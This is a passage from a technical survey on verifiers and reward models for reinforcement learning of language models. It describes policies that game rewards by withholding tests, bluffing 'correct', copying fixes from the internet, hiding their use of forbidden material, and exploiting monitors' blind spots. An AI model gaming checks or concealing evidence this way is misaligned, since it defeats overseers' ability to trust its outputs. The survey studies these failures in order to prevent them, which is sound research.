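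The measured rates also depend heavily on the oracle. One experiment changed only the oracle, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacker's answers and judge's scores. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two oracles flagged all 15 answers that Claude flagged. Claude was the oracle for the main results, so the 8 to 26% range may be too low. However, the experiment covered only one model's rubrics, and there were no independent human labels to check which oracle was right.

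The rubrics did better without an attacker. On 18 of the hard tasks, a model wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the researchers selected the one with the highest score. In 5 of these tasks, none of the answers was honest. In the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. This result is only limited reassurance, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers much more intensively than picking the best of five does.

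### When the policy controls the evidence

Once the verifier can return "cannot tell", developers have to decide how much reward the policy gets for that result. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for fixing the bug, 3 for keeping the null check and 2 for leaving the billing job working. The policy has earned the first 8 points. It can also include a test that runs the billing job, and the test has a 60% chance of passing. Without the test, the verifier returns "cannot tell" for the last criterion.

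| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Average score with the test | Score without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the criterion out of the score | 0.92 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Count it as failed | 0.92 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Give half credit | 0.92 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

Leaving an unsettled criterion out of the score rewards the policy for withholding the test, because the policy does better without the test unless it is certain to pass. The policy may learn to omit tests or suppress logs, which is another route to the deceptive inflation described earlier. More generally, supplying evidence raises the expected score only when its chance of success is higher than the share of credit that an unsettled criterion earns. If an unsettled criterion earns half credit, a policy with a 40% chance of passing would leave the test out.

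Counting "cannot tell" as a failure puts the burden of proof on the policy and removes any gain from hiding unfavorable evidence. But it penalizes true claims that nobody can prove. If a rubric requires proof that the module was not frozen, every change to the module loses the points when nobody can prove this, which again pushes the policy towards the clumsier patch outside the module.

### What silence reveals

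In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a burden of proof works well when sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie.

Suppose a good's quality is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and buyers pay what they expect the good to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 6, so sellers with goods worth 8 or 10 would prove it. Buyers would then pay silent sellers only 4, the average of the remaining goods, so the seller with a 6 would prove it too. That would lower the price for silent sellers to 3, and the seller with a 4 would also offer proof. Only the seller with a 2 has nothing to gain from proof, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's good is worth 2. In this setting,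 buyers' scepticism does not harm honest sellers, because every seller with a better good has already proved its quality.

The argument fails if some sellers have no proof. Suppose half of them, whatever their quality, cannot prove anything. Buyers then value silent sellers at about 5.1, so sellers who could prove a quality of 2 or 4 get more by staying quiet. A seller with an unprovable 10 also gets only 5.1, and would get 2 if buyers still assumed the worst. The argument also fails if proof costs more than it gains, if buyers accept false proof, or if they do not hold silence against the seller. A policy may face all of these conditions. Some true claims have no test, tests take effort to write, verifiers sometimes credit things that are not there, and a reward that leaves out unsettled criteria does not penalize silence.

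Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar choice in reinforcement learning. They asked models whether a Python program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm, or it could answer "correct", which the checker accepted without proof. On a buggy program, "correct" was a bluff that always paid b points, while an attempt to find the bug paid r points if it succeeded. If p is the chance of success, honesty pays better when

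p × r > b

This is the same comparison as in the billing example, with r as the full credit and b as the credit for an unsettled criterion. The researchers measured p before training and tested the prediction in seven conditions, including logic problems and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because training improved the models' proofs before bluffing could become dominant.

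Rewarding proof too heavily caused the opposite error. When p × r was twice b, both code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times b, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs. The researchers estimated that the harm begins at a ratio of about 2.2. One of the models started with a 73.5% success rate, so its reward for an unproved "correct" should be between roughly a third and just under three quarters of its reward for a proved bug. These figures come from small models and an artificial task, and would not transfer directly to code review.

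Giving no credit for unproved claims worked on the logic problems, where a model could prove whichever answer was true. Runs that rewarded only valid proofs stayed at least 90% honest. In a rubric, developers could likewise count a missing test as a failure if the policy can run the billing job. They could remove the criterion for every output when nobody could supply the evidence, as with the freeze. They have to decide this before training, because otherwise the policy can gain by making evidence appear unavailable.

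### Answers that nobody can check

All the rewards for verifiers in this section require someone to know the right answer during training. Developers can therefore train a verifier only on questions they can check, but it will also answer questions they can't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why those answers may be unreliable even if the verifier makes no mistakes in training.

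In one thought experiment, researchers imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must have an internal representation of the tampering, even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. The researchers add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

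Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator converts the system's internal representation of events into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan. In simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same reward. Their answers differ only when the evidence would mislead a person, and the training set contains no such cases.

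The same problem could arise in code review with a verifier that understands code better than its reviewers do.

| What the change does | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly deletes a null check | Reports a fault | Reports a fault | Fault |
| Deletes a null check, but the reviewer overlooks it | Reports a fault | Reports no fault | No fault |
| Breaks the billing job in a way no reviewer would notice | Reports a fault | Reports no fault | None |

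The first row cannot distinguish the reporters, and more questions of that kind would improve both equally. The second row favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator, because it fits the training labels better wherever reviewers made mistakes. A policy trained against the human simulator would learn to write changes whose faults reviewers cannot see.

The verifier has no information about the freeze, so it should abstain there, but in the last row of the table it has worked out the answer and might not report it. Training it to abstain could even hide the answer. If people label a question "cannot tell" whenever they cannot settle it, a verifier may learn to output "cannot tell" for any question that would puzzle a person, including questions it has worked out.

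Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly instead of becoming a human simulator, since the model has already done the work of understanding the situation. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible counterexample. Some proposed fixes fail this test. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator may give the same answer in many different situations. But Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would find possible.

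Some evidence suggests that models can retain knowledge that their answers do not express. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, models had learned to bluff, but a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity) could still identify the true answer. The researchers had fitted the probe on problems with known answers before the reinforcement learning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to draw out such knowledge by training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which kind it faces, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. To test whether such methods extend to questions people cannot check, researchers need questions whose answers they secretly know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) treats the easiest quarter of a dataset as questions people can check and the hardest quarter as questions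 they cannot.

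## Bringing more claims within the verifier's reach

Developers can choose what material the verifier has, as well as fitting the questions to that material. For example, if they supply the billing job and a way to run it, the verifier can settle the billing question in every case.

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes auxiliary from privileged information. Auxiliary information is anything someone could produce from the problem and the solution alone, such as a trace of the changed function running on empty input. It saves the verifier work but adds nothing the solution did not already imply. Privileged information, such as an answer key, has to come from elsewhere.

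The post assumes that the problem and the solution fully determine whether the solution is correct. This assumption fails when the verdict depends on a freeze. Auxiliary information can then bring a weak verifier closer to the information ceiling, but only privileged information can raise the ceiling.

### Answers that come with quotations

Developers can make the policy supply evidence for its claims. An early example is *WebGPT* (2021), a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web, collect short passages and cite them in its answers. Contractors demonstrated the task and compared answers, checking whether the cited passages supported each claim.

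*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system from DeepMind called GopherCite. It receives a question and pages from a Google search, then writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage in the document, so the model cannot invent one.

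Raters judged whether each response was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two responses. The developers trained a reward model to predict these judgements and used it to train the policy and to pick the best of many sampled answers.

GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a filtered set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. The developers also used the reward model's score to decide when GopherCite should decline to answer. When it declined about a third of the questions, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

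Checking whether a quotation supports an answer is much easier than checking whether the answer is true, but a false answer can have good support. GopherCite treated every page that its search returned as reliable, and Menick and colleagues found that it could pick misleading quotations even from authoritative sources. In code review, a policy might claim that the billing job never calls the changed function, and quote a code comment that says so. The quotation would be exact and would support the claim, but the comment might be three years out of date. Because the policy chooses what to quote, training favours comments that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are current. A verifier that could search the code for calls to the function could check the claim without relying on the comment.

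The raters' instructions also reintroduced some hidden context, because raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. This keeps some false answers from earning a reward, but the reward model has to predict a label that depends partly on what the rater already knew.

### Reference solutions and test runs

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on rewards for coding agents, describes a problem very similar to the running example. The team builds training tasks from real code changes on GitHub. The purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or maintainers' expectations that the task description leaves out. Some descriptions refer to private Slack conversations.

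The team built a judge to find such tasks before training. The judge can read the project's files, run commands and inspect the tests. It assesses whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The team then tried also giving the judge the reference patch, which is the change the project had accepted.

| Judge's material | Description is clear (F1) | Tests match the description (F1) |
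|---|---|---|
| Task, project, tests and worked examples | 92.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, plus the reference patch | 90.8% | 81.2% |

The reference patch improved the judge's performance on the harder question and slightly reduced it on the easier one. On the harder question, recall (the share of positive cases the judge found) rose from 79% to 87%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 47 positive cases, so the improvement would be four more cases found. Seeing the patch may also make an unclear description look clearer to the judge than it is to an agent that never receives the patch.

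Removing the tasks that the judge rejected improved a policy's results on two of three coding benchmarks and left the third about the same. Developers can therefore save compute by using privileged information once, to choose the training tasks, and then rewarding the policy with ordinary tests.

For web pages, the team added the results of running the code. Its earlier judges read the source code or looked at screenshots, neither of which shows whether a menu opens when clicked. In the newer judge, a model first lists actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records what happens. Another model then compares the recording and the code with a checklist.

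Policies trained against the earlier judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The model plans all the actions in advance, so the recording the judge sees may still miss a fault that appears only after an unexpected sequence of clicks.

Users' reactions are another source of evidence. The Qwen team collected conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each user reply as approval, rejection or neither, quoting the words that justified the label. Of these replies, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team trained the policy directly on these labels, arguing that a reward model would compress users' varied intentions into a proxy that the policy could exploit. It reports gains on five internal benchmarks,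 including one of 13.3 points. The classifier also recorded whether each complaint was fair, but it had only the conversation as evidence, so a user who rejected good code because of a code freeze, without mentioning the freeze, would seem unfair.

### How the policy reached its answer

Tests check only the finished code, so an agent can pass them by copying the original fix from the internet instead of working it out. The Qwen team had removed later changes from the projects' version histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it, but agents still retrieved solutions in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% overall.

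The team therefore gave a monitor the full record of each attempt, including commands, network requests, files opened and edits made. The monitor lowers the reward when the record matches a known shortcut, such as opening the page that shows the original fix. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
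|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the policy trained without the monitor. But the same monitor supplied both the training penalty and these measurements. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor does not recognise, that shortcut appears in the table as honest work.

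A record of commands does not reveal everything that influenced an answer. Menick and colleagues warn that even a good supporting quotation may not be why the model gave its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested what happens when a reward model has no information about the real reason. They gave an 8-billion-parameter policy a set of maths problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. In a second test, the policy had to choose a pronoun for someone with a stated profession without relying on stereotypes.

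The reward model gave high scores to correct maths answers that did not mention the book, and lower scores to correct answers that disclosed its use. It could not detect whether the book had also been used for the answers that did not mention it. The researchers then sampled 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

| | One answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers | 74.7% | 93.3% |
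| Maths: answers that admit using the book | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Maths: advantage from having the solution | 17.0 points | 15.1 points |
| Pronouns: stereotypical answers | 56.9% | 73.1% |
| Pronouns: answers that admit the influence | 22.9% | 32.6% |
| Pronouns: increase from naming the profession | 7.9 points | 23.1 points |

The pronoun results are the clearer evidence, because the profession's influence on the answers almost tripled while admissions rose much less. In maths, the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, so most of the rise in accuracy came from choosing better answers rather than from using the solution more. But when the researchers trained the policy on the reward model's preferences, the forbidden material's influence grew in both tests.

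Ferreira and colleagues run the policy again without the forbidden material, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the response saying that the policy used the forbidden material, and then have the reward model score the response. They report that this reduced misleading explanations in both tests. The method works only if somebody knows in advance which material to remove. It can also miss cases where the policy copied the solution but would have reached the same answer without it.

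Training optimises any evidence used to compute the reward, which is why OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

### Reasoning that a program can check

Where the reward does depend on reasoning, developers can at least check that the reasoning's claims are true. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for chess, where a strong chess program can supply the facts. They call the method verifiable process supervision.

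They first trained language models on 10,000 analyses with a fixed format. Each analysis considers three moves and makes specific claims about them, such as "It captures the pawn on f4" or that Black's chance of winning is 87.03%. The fixed format lets a simple program extract the claims without having to interpret free text. During reinforcement learning, the program compares them with the rules of chess and with the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine. The reward is

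format + right move + λ Σ wₖrₖ

where rₖ is the score for one type of claim, wₖ is its weight, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights change during training to favour the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| | After learning the format | Rewarded for moves only | Rewarded for moves and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
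| Chooses the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in claimed chances of winning | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Predicted next moves that match Stockfish's | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
| Recommends the move it rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

Accuracy more than doubled when the model was rewarded only for its moves, but its explanations got worse. In over a quarter of positions, it recommended a move other than the one it had just rated highest. Rewarding the claims as well prevented this without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in school mathematics.

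Unlike a reward for matching a human's reasons, this reward does not depend on which claims a reviewer mentioned. A reward model for code could likewise have to state which checks a change deletes and which files call the changed function, and a program could confirm both. But each type of claim needs its own source of truth, and there is no equivalent of Stockfish for judging whether code is readable. The method also does not show whether the claims influenced the choice of move.

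### Checking the verifier's own criticisms

Many criticisms do not fit a fixed format, but once a verifier has reported a particular fault, confirming it is usually easier than finding it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a verifier for mathematical proofs.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists any faults and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on whether it used the right format and how close its score s′ came to the mathematicians' score s:

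R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

This reward does not depend on the list of faults, so a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score, justify it with a fault that does not exist, and still earn the full reward. A policy revising its proof would then waste effort on the invented fault.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether each reported fault is really in the proof and whether the faults justify the score. It gives a report 0 if all the reported faults are wrong, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they are all valid. A report with valid faults can still drop to 0.5 if its wording or score is wrong. The verifier's new reward is

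R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_score is the term 1 − |s′ − s| and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

Suppose a proof has one real gap and the mathematicians scored it 0.5. The table assumes the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the verifier reports | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real gap and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
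| Only an invented gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original reward would have been the same for the first three reports. The last row shows a remaining weakness. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any report that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score penalises a missed fault, so for this proof the verifier's expected reward is higher if it doesn't report a gap that has less than a 50% chance of being real.

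With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But some improvement was expected, because the meta-verifier measured that quality and its ratings were part of the reward. The meta-verifier also did not count faults that the verifier missed.

The results of the policy trained with this verifier are stronger evidence. The policy also had to assess each proof it wrote. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. A policy that wrote a worthless proof received a reward of 0.24 if it described the faults accurately and nothing if it claimed the proof was correct. Human experts judged that the final system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.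 These results required a lot of computation, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 checks of each.

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and every report of a fault was put to a vote across several meta-verification checks. If enough reports with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score, and if no reported fault survived, it received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling.

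An earlier case is CriticGPT (2024), which OpenAI trained to write criticisms of code. People inserted bugs into programs for its training, so the developers knew at least one fault that a good criticism should report.

Meta-verification does not solve the problem of hidden context. A meta-verifier that rejected every fault it could not confirm would penalize the reward model for mentioning a real freeze. If the meta-verifier instead learned from experts who knew about the freezes, it would have to guess about them, just as the reward model does.

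### Training solutions to be easy to check

Developers can also train the policy to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

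The researchers then set up a game between a large prover model and a much smaller verifier. They instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. After each round, they retrain the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from earlier rounds.

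Ideally, the game produces completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same type can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a prover have both properties exactly when they are at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes that the provers can use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models are more limited and partly random, and training may not find the equilibrium, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee these properties in practice.

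In the experiments, the verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check, although people played no part in the training. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, but the researchers warn that this part of the study may have had design flaws. The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap the paper calls a legibility tax.

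The method worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. Training became unstable when the verifier used only one ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The method also needs known answers to train both the prover and the verifier, and these are available for school maths but not for most code reviews.

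### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large code change. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system uses a different version. The judge then has to check only the version, not the whole change.

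Debate breaks down when a flaw exists but neither side can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test can prove that the number is not prime, so both sides know that at least one claim is false. But finding the false claim means factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The honest opponent has to challenge one of the claims and will probably pick a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

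In their solution, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely it is that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two systems break that subclaim down in the same way, until a person judges the last one. Leaving aside a factor that makes later rounds worth more, the prover's reward for a subclaim is

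D × (answer − probability)

where D is 1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if it called it too high, and the answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator says that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average reward is

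0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that the probability is too high also earns nothing on average. The estimator can state, without finding the flaw, that exactly one subclaim is false and that the overall claim is therefore false.

The main theorem shows that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed positive reward against any estimator, while an estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero. The honest prover's guarantee depends on two assumptions, which may fail for a small share of questions:

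- Provability means that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that its argument might lead to.
- Stability means that small errors about the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would require reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the positive ones, so ρ is 4. For an argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails, ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With three levels, the guaranteed reward is about 0.004 when ρ is 4 and 0.0001 when ρ is 10.

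An honest prover can lose even when it is right if its only arguments are more fragile than the chosen ρ allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from dishonest ones. The estimator's guarantee needs neither assumption, but it requires computation that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theory suits arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time.

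In a July 2026 revision, the researchers corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. The corrected theorem shows that the prover will nearly always answer correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first, but it does not show that training will reach such an equilibrium.

Debate also depends on what the judge can look up. In the library example, the judge needs access to the production system, and would need a record of the freeze if the outcome depended on it.

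## Testing whether a reward model judges what it was meant to judge

Better evidence improves a reward model only if the model's judgements depend on that evidence, which the usual test does not measure. In that test, developers set aside some labelled comparisons before training, then count how often the trained model scores the response labelled as better above the other.

A reward model can agree with most labels by using a shortcut. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the winning responses are longer than the losing ones. A model can reach 80% accuracy on it by counting tokens. Held-out labels from the same source contain the same pattern, so testing on them won't reveal the shortcut.

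They can even favour it. In the running example, a verifier that cannot see freezes guesses the verdict correctly 59% of the time. Suppose it also uses the length of the description. It then predicts rejection for the quarter of changes with short descriptions, 62% of which the reviewer rejects, and acceptance for the others, 66% of which the reviewer accepts. Its accuracy is

0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.65

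A developer who chose between these two models by accuracy would pick the one that a policy can fool by writing more. The fidelity score might reveal this flaw because it also requires matching reasons, but it needs trustworthy reference reasons.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how well accuracy on a public benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. A smaller set of prompts has several right answers. For example, when the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score every real colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green.

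RewardBench 2 used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The weakest reward models produced worse policies than the others, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar policies, which averaged about 60.3, the same as a simpler training method had reached. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, because they were built on a different model from the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

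Part of the reason is that best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Reinforcement learning also keeps changing the policy, so the reward model soon has to score outputs unlike those in the benchmark.

### Deleting parts of the input

Developers can learn more about what a score depends on by changing the input. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that judge maths solutions this way. They deleted the question, deleted some or all of the solution's steps, paired solutions with the wrong questions, or changed the numbers in the question. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least.

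The researchers also used the altered reward models' scores to choose which of several solutions to keep. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with different reward models.

| What the reward model receives | Qwen, best of 16 | Llama, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one answer, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
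| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Selection with the reward model raised the Qwen policy's score by 2.1 points. Deleting the question reduced that gain by only 0.4 points, as Xu and colleagues stress, but that is about a fifth of it. With the Llama policy, the gain fell by 3 of 10.4 points, or 29%.

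The reward models also took the question into account. With the wrong question attached, using their scores to select among the Llama policy's answers was slightly worse than taking a single answer. Changing the numbers in the question also changed the scores a lot, as it should, since the solution no longer answers the question.

A likely explanation is that a solution usually repeats the question's numbers, so the question adds little information. The candidates were also all attempts at the same problem, and few would have been sound solutions to a different one. The results show that these reward models can judge solutions largely by checking whether they are internally consistent. A policy might exploit this by misreading a hard problem as an easy one and solving that one correctly, but the study did not train a policy to test this.

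### Testing a checklist one criterion at a time

Checklists allow a more exact test because each criterion specifies what its answer should depend on. A developer can remove the evidence for one criterion and see whether only the answer for that criterion changes.

Suppose a person has confirmed that a code change keeps its null check and includes a test with empty input. The table shows how several edits should affect a good verifier's answers.

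| Edit | Does the change keep the null check? | Does a test use empty input? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the null check from the code | No | Yes |
| Put ordinary input in the test but keep its name | Yes | No |
| Withhold the test files | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Lengthen the description | Yes | Yes |

Changing the test's input makes the criterion false, but withholding the test files only makes it impossible to tell whether the criterion is true. A verifier that answers "no" in both cases has not learned to abstain when evidence is missing.

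The developer repeats the edits on many code changes and records how often each answer changes. The verifier should also judge some unedited changes twice, because its answers may vary by chance. The results might look like this:

| Edit | Null-check answer changes | Empty-input answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| None, verifier run again | 2% | 3% |
| Null check deleted | 96% | 4% |
| Empty input replaced in the test | 12% | 60% |

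Here the verifier judges null checks well. But in 40% of cases it still credits the test with covering empty input after that input has been removed, perhaps because of the test's name. Changing the test also changes the verifier's answer about the null check in 12% of cases, far more than chance would explain, so a weak test seems to lower the verifier's rating of unrelated code.

Passing every check in a small sample proves little. A verifier that fails 3% of these checks on average still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row.

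An edit that deletes a null check may also make a supplied test fail, in which case an answer about passing tests should change too. A crude deletion can also leave an empty function, which reveals that the output was edited. Developers should include outputs from late in training, when the policy may have found new ways to earn credit. The procedure cannot show whether the checklist is complete or its weights are sensible.

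It also works on a model that predicts verdicts. Lengthening a one-line description, for instance, would expose the shortcut that held-out accuracy rewarded.

### Accurate scores that hardly differ

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy poorly. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 put three outputs in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but provide a much weaker signal for changing the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how spread out the scores are with reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an output's score and the mean score for outputs the policy is likely to write.

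They prove that the time training needs to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The result applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward.

To test the theory, the researchers treated one strong reward model as the ground truth and used it to label data for weaker ones. Some of the data came from the policy's own outputs and some from a public dataset of other responses. They also made a version of the ground truth that kept its ranking but compressed its scores. The table shows some of the reward models, with their rewards on a common scale.

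| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained with the compressed ground truth improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models. For roughly the first two passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and reward hacking could make it fall.

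After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. One was built to be perfectly accurate with low variance, so the negative correlation is partly due to the design.

The table also shows why developers should test a reward model on outputs from the policy it will train. Of the learned models, the one trained on the public dataset was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's outputs. In further experiments, Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between policies.

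For a yes-or-no target, the variance depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a share p of its outputs pass, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when almost everything fails or almost everything passes. The algorithm described at the start divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences, but it can do nothing with a group whose rewards are all the same. In a group of 16, the chance of that is

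p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

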